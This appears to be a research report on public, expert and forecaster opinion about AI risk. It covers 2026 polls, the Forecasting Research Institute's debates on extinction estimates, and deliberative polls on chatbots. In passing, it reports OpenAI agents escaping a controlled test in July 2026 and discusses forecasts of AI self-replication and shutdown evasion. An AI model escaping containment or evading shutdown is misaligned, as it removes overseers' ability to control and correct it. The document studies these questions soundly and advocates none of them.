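The heads of some AI companies moved toward the public on policy in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed slower development. Most Americans had wanted this for some time. Nearly three-quarters of adults in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and may have chosen wording that favours its cause, but 71% of respondents in a May 2026 YouGov poll also said AI development was moving "too fast".

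The executives' estimates probably changed less than their policy. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly treated the danger as serious by signing the extinction statement in 2023. They and the public also have different dangers in mind. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing it. A person who fears fraudsters and an executive who fears losing control of his own systems can both support a slower pace for these different reasons, which would be an incompletely theorized agreement.

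The agreement is also loose. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting standards. When tech leaders met Trump at the White House in late September, he said they had signed a "constitution" under which they would police themselves. The industry is also divided. Birnbaum reported in March that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates in the midterms and lobbying for light regulation.

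Far less is known about the companies' ordinary staff. One resignation and one published probability show that some employees are alarmed, but those who speak out may differ greatly from their colleagues.

The timing of the surveys makes it hard to tell whether the incidents changed academic experts' views. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey answered long before the incidents, and the small Cybernews poll of October 2026 has no earlier round to compare it with. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could show a change if the institute repeats the questions it asked in spring 2026.

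The public and academic researchers stress a similar kind of danger, since malicious use also came first in University College London's survey of researchers. That similarity may well predate 2026.

### Why these polls cannot show what caused a change

If a pollster had found concern about extinction ten points higher in October than in June, the incidents would be one of several possible causes. During the same months, Americans argued about data centres, electricity prices and jobs while politicians campaigned for the November elections. Pessimism had also been growing before July, and might have kept growing without any break-in. Since the incidents and the warnings came within weeks of each other, no poll could measure how much each had contributed.

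To isolate the effect of the news, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who lived through the same months without hearing it. The 31% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who did not say they had followed the companies' appeals are probably not such a group, because people who follow such news tend to differ from those who don't in education, age and interest in politics. Any of these could explain a difference in their fears. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by assigning headlines at random, which made their groups alike on average in everything except what they had read.

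Interviewing the same people repeatedly would remove one source of error, which is that a new sample may simply contain more worried people than the last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,320 American adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 of them had also taken part in its previous wave in February and March. If the centre asks them the same questions again, it can tell whether individuals changed their minds, but not why.

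The same caution applies to the flat results. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life stayed level from March to September, but that does not prove the incidents had no effect. Opinion might have recovered without them, as it had in Gallup's surveys over the two years before 2026.

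## What happens when disagreeing experts argue at length

Polls cannot separate the effect of an incident from the effects of other events in the same months. Researchers get closer to a controlled test when they recruit people who disagree, have them argue for weeks, and record each person's estimates before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 and again in 2023, and both times most of the disagreement remained.

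### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had more than a hundred participants. Some were specialists, including published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, who had shown their accuracy mostly on political questions that resolved within two years.

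*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-stage tournament that included four months of discussion. The organisers asked participants to estimate the probability of threats to humanity over short and long periods and to explain their reasoning. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
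|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much.

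*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several readers of the results who suspected that the debate had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants were new to the arguments about human extinction from AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird recalled that comments and chat messages in the teams dwindled as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, a longer debate between better-informed people should bring the estimates together.

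### A second attempt with 22 people

The institute next ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023, to test that possibility. In this kind of joint study, people who disagree must describe each other's views fairly and work out together what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven participants were sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. They had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The institute expected each to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved the concerned group.

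The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe was defined as extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below a million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual idea of existential risk because it excludes a world in which AI ruled over billions of surviving people. One of the concerned participants lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such futures.

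The sceptics began by reading essays about AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view before looking for questions whose answers might change their minds. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The participants also debated on an online forum, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

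| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error.

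The debate itself explains only part of this small convergence. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited how politicians and the public had reacted to AI in the months after GPT-4's release. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of the extinction statement that leading figures in the field published on 30 May. Arguments did move some of the sceptics a little. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering the dangers of a period in which AI systems were gaining control over people, and the chance that such systems would not care about people at all.

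Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main obstacle to agreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person can summarise an argument without fully grasping it. Some participants also complained that the other group had misread them, and three members of the concerned group were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

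### How the researchers scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The researchers looked for cruxes that would be answered by 2030, so that people would not have to wait until 2100 to learn who was right. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions that got closer study.

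For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an AI catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. This is possible because a consistent person's current estimate of catastrophe must equal the average of their estimates with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is.

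The value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. With C for the crux and U for the ultimate question, whether AI causes a catastrophe, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(C)\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(P(U \mid \neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

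$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many estimates were very low, and they considered a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The second change still scores higher, at about 0.0015 against 0.0002, but the ratio between the two is smaller than it would be in percentage points.

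In their example, a forecaster called Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The divergence between her old and new estimates is about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, and weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a value of information (VOI) of 0.0045. An infallible oracle who told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so the crux gives her about 2% of the most she could learn, which was a good score for the concerned group.

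A similar measure, the value of discrimination, estimates whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer. It is the current distance between their estimates minus the distance expected after the question resolves. The distance is the sum of the divergences in each direction, and the expected distance is calculated using a compromise between the two people's views of how likely each answer is. A positive result means they should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

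### What the best crux would achieve

The table gives median answers for five of the questions. Each median comes from a separate ranking of the participants, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance it happens | Catastrophe estimate if it does | Catastrophe estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
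| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their own estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
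| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The METR question did most to bring the two sides together. Some version of it was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In one typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael, Blake is a sceptic at 0.2% and Yael is a concerned participant at 22.9%. If an evaluator finds the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If none does, Yael's will fall to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to about 19. Both think the second outcome is more likely, and on average they can expect the gap to close by about one point, which is 5.35% of the disagreement on the study's logarithmic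 scale.

So the best crux works mainly by reassuring the concerned side if the abilities don't appear. The median sceptic would become ten times more worried if they did appear, but gives that only a 1% chance. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or above, because their estimate would then already have to be higher than 0.1%. One sceptic noticed this problem in their own forecast during the project. They saw about an even chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and so raised it tenfold.

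Learning the answers to several questions that dominate public argument would not change the typical participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group. One was whether the American government would require tests of AI systems before their release, which the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance and the median sceptic 10%. The same was true of whether AI would become a partisan issue and whether it would speed up economic growth.

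The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would pay close attention if leading alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, became less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would ignore such a change. The researchers who ran the study expect the answer to push the groups apart, because the concerned will become more worried if the alignment researchers stay worried, while the sceptics will not change their views.

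These scores are rough. Only eleven people answered on each side, and the ranking of many questions changed when the researchers simulated other samples. Answers also shifted when participants spent longer on them. When participants considered a future in which AI had killed growing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Participants also did not always predict their own reactions well. They expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but half of those who lowered their estimates gave policy as the reason.

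### When shared evidence can close a gap

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone's estimate. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. To update, a person multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

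Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The concerned group's probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to about 71% (odds of 0.25 to 2.5), while the sceptics' rises from 0.12% to about 1.2% (odds of about 0.0012 to 0.012). Both groups have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

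| How many times likelier the evidence is if catastrophe is coming | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Concerned odds divided by sceptics' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 208 |
| One tenth | 2.4% | 0.01% | 2 | 208 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 | 208 |
| 58 | 94% | 6.5% | 87 | 208 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 | 208 |

The last column stays the same because each update multiplies both sides' odds by the same number. Alarming evidence first widens the gap in percentage points. The gap peaks at 87 points when the evidence is about 58 times more likely if a catastrophe will happen than if it won't. The groups come together again only once the evidence is overwhelming. Four independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more likely if a catastrophe will happen, would be enough. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap from the start, so the METR question helps mainly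 if the answer is no.

The ratio between the two groups' odds can shrink only if the groups read the evidence differently, so that alarming evidence moves the sceptics more or reassuring evidence moves the concerned group more. Alarming evidence can move the sceptics more when it contradicts what they expected but fits what the concerned group expected. On the METR question, the median sceptic's odds would rise about tenfold if the dangerous abilities appeared, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%, so the ratio between the medians would fall from about 333 to 33. Reassurance could come from the alignment researchers. If three of the five halved their estimates, the concerned median would drop to 6% while the sceptics' stayed at 0.10%, and the ratio would fall to about 64.

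Evidence can also widen the ratio, or push people in opposite directions, when they disagree about what it means. The researchers asked about transformative growth, meaning a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Across the two groups, ten participants said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The concerned group gave such growth a median chance of 43% and the sceptics 2%, so it would greatly surprise the sceptics, but it might not bring agreement.

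Based on their count, Koçak and colleagues suggested that evidence could in principle resolve most root disagreements about existential risk, but that evidence may not exist until after 2030, or may need to be far stronger than any single test could supply.

### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The list included extinction, the death of half of humanity, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The cause could be misuse of AI, accidents or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The groups agreed much more about these outcomes than about extinction or collapse by 2100.

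| Median chance of at least one severe outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Broadening the outcomes greatly narrowed the gap between the groups, even without extending the period. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics', but its median for the wider list of outcomes by 2100 was less than five times theirs. Much of the headline dispute is therefore about whether AI would kill nearly everyone, which the sceptics think would be very hard to do. The sceptics were slightly more worried about people misusing AI in ways that made human life much worse, with a median of 4% against the concerned group's 2%.

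Changing the definition does not remove the whole gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median estimate was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

The groups also agreed that AI will become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before companies put new systems to use. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist without being widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned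 group.

*Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025). There is no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, so the agreement over that period deserves less confidence than the disagreement over this century. Still, the agreement weakens the idea that sceptics think AI is harmless. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who was about as worried as the concerned group about very bad outcomes but thought extinction about five times less likely, objected that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

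Several sceptics also said that their low estimates were still high enough to worry them. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high". Price's aviation rule is based on the same reasoning, which would let the two groups agree on priorities without agreeing on a probability.

### Why neither side moved

Karger and colleagues blame the lack of feedback on long-range forecasts. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody will ever check their forecasts. Few people who predict the state of the world in 2100 will live to see their score, so they risk less embarrassment than someone who predicts next year's events. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.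 They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

McCluskey's experience fits this account. He wrote that he had spent so long on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a constant topic, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress was largely hype. The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weaker evidence, because people who sincerely believe that AI is safe now and will be deadly later would produce it too. Sceptics' forecasts for 2100 can't be scored any time soon either, so the lack of feedback could also explain why they held to their low estimates.

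Rosenberg and colleagues offer the more charitable explanation that discussion supplied little new evidence. People who start from different positions and exchange arguments they have mostly heard before have no reason to move toward each other's views. The table of Bayesian updates supports this, since even strong shared evidence can leave two rational people far apart. But that result also means we cannot tell from a failure to converge which side reasoned well.

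The way the institute chose participants probably contributed too. The sceptics still put extinction below 1% after months of argument in the tournament. The institute recruited the concerned group through a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The project therefore provides little evidence about researchers between the two extremes, such as the typical respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who gave 5%. People nearer the middle might persuade each other more easily.

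The institute also picked the two groups for their strong disagreement, which is why they started so far apart. Their views differed in the first place partly because they had different ideas about what happens by default. Sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events to all go wrong. If five steps each have a 25% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all five is about 0.1%. Concerned participants thought survival would require several things to all go right. If there are three, each with a 90% chance, humanity has a 73% chance of surviving and a 27% chance of perishing. These figures are invented, but they are close to the two groups' starting medians. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about whether extinction or survival is the outcome that needs many things to happen.

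The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics argued that theories about complex events usually turn out to be wrong, and several wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they believed in it. Concerned participants thought that past events were a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, and noted that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Each side could name cases in which the other's method had failed. Neither trusted the other's judgment, so a change of mind on one side would not have persuaded the other.

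A longer or more intense project might do better. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest smaller groups of people who work well together, more time in person and help from research staff. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect much. The sceptics spent more than twice as many hours on the project as the concerned group, yet their median moved by 0.02 points.

### Forecasts that have come due

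Participants in the tournament also predicted when an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The specialists predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems. Both predictions were too late, the specialists' by about five years and the superforecasters' by about ten.

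One question cannot establish which group forecasts AI better, and the answer to this one would have had little effect on the larger dispute. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant would have been slightly less worried if AI solved them.

The superforecasters in the institute's later panel have raised their forecast of AI's impact. But the panel may not include the same people as the earlier projects, and a forecast of AI's impact is not a forecast of extinction risk.

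The METR question remains harder to judge. When OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test in July 2026, they behaved in a way the sceptics had said would concern them. But the answer is yes only if an evaluator concludes that AI can devise a strategy for copying itself, gather resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. One sceptic had warned in 2023 that a system might only just meet these conditions, and that this would prompt people to strengthen their defences.

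Most of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the tournament's median superforecaster will put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust one group's forecast for 2100, even if that group proves much more accurate by 2030.

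## What citizens conclude after learning and discussion

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project already had settled opinions when they began eight weeks of argument. Most members of the public have thought far less about AI, so information and discussion may change their views more. Organisers have tried this with deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, which give a cross-section of the public time, reading material and access to experts.

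### How the two procedures work

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford University in the 1980s, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper that uses such polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people's views. The polls are meant to show what the public would think about an issue if everyone had the chance to study it.

A poll on chatbots in October 2023 shows the steps. Meta, the owner of Facebook, organised this "Community Forum" with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how it worked:

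1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them said they would like to take part.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, which received no material and joined no discussion.
3. Participants received a briefing on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had vetted it.
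4. They discussed the proposals by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and stepped in when someone was uncivil.
5. Each group wrote questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with each other.
6. After the weekend, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group answered the survey again.

The control group is there because people's answers change between two surveys even when nothing happens in between. The researchers therefore subtract one change from the other:

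$$\text{effect} = (\text{participants after} - \text{participants before}) - (\text{controls after} - \text{controls before})$$

Random assignment should make the two groups alike, but only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who aren't. YouGov's panels also consist of volunteers. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and consider them representative of each country, but this cannot remove a difference in interest. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

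A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members, meets for longer and ends with recommendations that the members write themselves. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states. They met three times over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life, with AI as one of several topics. In Switzerland, a technical university in Lausanne ran an assembly of 40 randomly selected French-speaking residents. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that they produced 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

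Citizens' assemblies usually lack a control group, so they can show what participants recommend after studying a subject, but not how much studying it changed their minds.

### What moved in the polls on AI

Stanford's lab has since run more polls of this kind.

| Event | Participants | Control group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, 2022 | 6,342 in 32 countries | 6,101 | Safety and harassment in virtual worlds |
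| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 in 4 countries | 1,108 | How chatbots should treat users |
| Meta forum, 2024 | About 900 in 5 countries | About 1,000 | How AI agents should treat users |
| National poll, October 2025 | 202 across the United States, 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 | Proposals in Colorado's AI law |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Not mentioned in the announcement | How companies should build and deploy AI agents |

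In the 2023 forum, participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The next table gives the statistically significant changes in these ratings, net of changes in the control group.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15 | No clear change | −0.49 | −0.60 |
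| Chatbots may use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.57 | No clear change | +0.99 | +0.51 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, if the user knows | No clear change | No clear change | +0.70 | No clear change |
| Users may have romantic relationships with chatbots, if they know what they are talking to | No clear change | +0.60 | No clear change | No clear change |
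| Chatbots should draw mainly on the user's national organisations | No clear change | +1.01 | No clear change | No clear change |

Participants in three countries became more willing to let chatbots remember them, provided the user stayed in control, and more opposed to secret use of the same data. Their views changed on the conditions for using the technology, which a poll on whether people like AI would not measure.

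Views on most proposals changed little. Of the 144 comparisons across the four countries, 30 showed a significant effect, when chance alone would produce about seven. The German results need extra caution because participants and controls already disagreed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event. Five of the eight significant German changes concerned those 13 proposals, and all five narrowed the original difference. Differences that are partly due to luck tend to shrink when measured again, even if the event had no effect.

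Participants also became more favourable to AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, by similar amounts in Brazil and Germany, and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls only on the policy proposals, so it is unclear how much of the increase the forum caused. Some participants may have come to see AI more favourably by trying it, since the share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys.

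Of all the statements about AI that participants judged, the one that gained the most agreement across the four countries was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Other worries eased, such as the fear that students will lose the ability to think critically. Slovic's affect heuristic suggests that all the perceived risks would fall as people came to like the technology more, but only some did.

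The 2024 forum took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports large increases in people's sense of AI's benefits in several of these countries. Participants became less inclined to think that AI would reduce loneliness, whereas those in the four countries of the 2023 forum had become more inclined to think that chatbots would. Participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still struggled with technical points such as why chatbots invent false answers.

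In the industry-wide forum, people in the United States and India answered questions about AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if companies added safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. The announcement gives no percentages, so the size of any change in opinion is unknown.

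The October 2025 national poll dealt most directly with legislation. Its proposals came from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covered software that predicts or decides things about people, not chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists AI in the workplace, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems among the poll's topics. These topics all concern near-term harms. Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower one, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

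The lab's summary of the poll gives the topics and sample sizes but not how opinions changed. The sample sizes limit what the poll could detect. In the American part of the 2023 forum, with 393 participants and about 240 controls, most changes had to reach about half a point on the ten-point scale to be distinguishable from chance. If opinions vary as much in Colorado, the poll's comparison of 52 people with 67 could detect only changes of more than a point, and almost no opinions in the 2023 forum changed that much.

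### Who set the questions

Meta worked with Stanford on the design of the 2023 forum and chose the four countries, which the organisers describe as having many Meta users. The partners in the industry-wide forum were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and some answered participants' questions. In its announcements, Stanford names the companies as collaborators but does not say who paid.

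The agenda has a greater influence. Participants in the Meta forums considered how a chatbot or agent should behave toward its user, including whether it should use humor, flirt or remember things. They weren't asked whether companies should build much more powerful systems, or how fast. A briefing can be balanced on each proposal and still leave out the questions that divide experts most.

The topic and the speakers may also determine which way opinion moves. The audience at Harvard in March 2026 grew more worried about extinction after hearing a writer whose book predicts it. Alice Siu of the Stanford lab said in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* that the 2023 forum's shift toward optimism was "especially notable among those previously unfamiliar with AI". The people with the least prior knowledge seem to have moved most at both events, though in opposite directions. The two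 audiences were recruited very differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a finding that deliberation makes people optimistic about AI probably holds only for deliberation about everyday products.

In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban note that it is still unclear whether the rise in optimism differs by age, gender, education or income. They look for such differences in the 2023 data.

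### Whether any panel has judged catastrophic risk

No deliberative poll or citizens' assembly appears to have measured its members' opinions about catastrophic risk or loss of control before and after discussion.

The nearest attempt to find out is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), which asked members of the public which risks matter most. Participants wanted regulation and rejected a "Wild West". They worried about misuse of language models and about relying too heavily on technology that nobody fully understands, but they cared more about good governance of AI than about any specific risk. If that holds more widely, much of the public could support oversight of both near-term harms and extinction risk without first deciding which matters more.

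Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* reports a similar view from an American assembly, where most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". Neither the American conclusions nor the Swiss proposals required anyone to estimate the probability of a disaster.

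### Toward experts, toward each other, or toward firmer opinions

The Meta forums surveyed only the public, so they cannot show that citizens move toward experts' views. That would require asking both groups the same questions. Still, some of the changes suggest movement in that direction. Participants ended up with a better opinion of AI's effects, and perceived benefits account for most of the gap in average opinion between experts and the public. Participants also became more aware of bias, which fits the Aachen study, in which experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to favour certain groups. It is unknown whether citizens would also adopt the experts' higher probability of a major AI disaster.

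The evidence is better on whether citizens move toward each other. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed the individual answers from Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums. It measured the spread of opinion on each question and "opinion mixing", which is how much discussion changes participants' ranking by how strongly they agree with a proposal.

Suppose Ana supports a proposal more strongly than Ben before the discussion. If both move halfway toward the average, the spread shrinks but Ana is still the stronger supporter. If Ben is persuaded and Ana develops doubts, they may swap places while the spread stays the same. Goyal and colleagues compare every pair of participants in this way and calculate Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The share that swapped is therefore (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 1 means that no pair swapped and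 a τ of 0 means that half did.

| Median across questions | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that swapped order | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Change in the spread of opinion (variance) | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which the spread grew | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

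About a third of pairs swapped places in the control groups, which had no discussion. Many people evidently hold loose opinions on these subjects and answer somewhat differently when asked again. Discussion raised the share by only about three percentage points, but it did so on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people were reconsidering their positions. Tired participants who answered the last survey carelessly would also produce more swaps, and the measure does not distinguish between the two explanations.

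Deliberation did not reliably bring people's opinions closer together. In 2022, people who only answered the questions twice converged more than people who deliberated, and participants ended up further apart on 28 of the 71 questions. In 2023, when the subject was chatbots, deliberation brought participants closer on 40 of 44 questions. Chang and colleagues also found that chatbot users and non-users generally moved toward each other, although the gap widened on a few proposals. Other research is also mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, of which about half found more polarization after discussion and about half found less.

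The effect on people without an opinion is clearer. In the 2023 forum, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and stayed at about 8% among controls. In 2022, it fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. Participants who began at the extremes moved toward the middle slightly more than controls did. Chang and colleagues add that some participants became more confident in their original view after weighing the opposing arguments.

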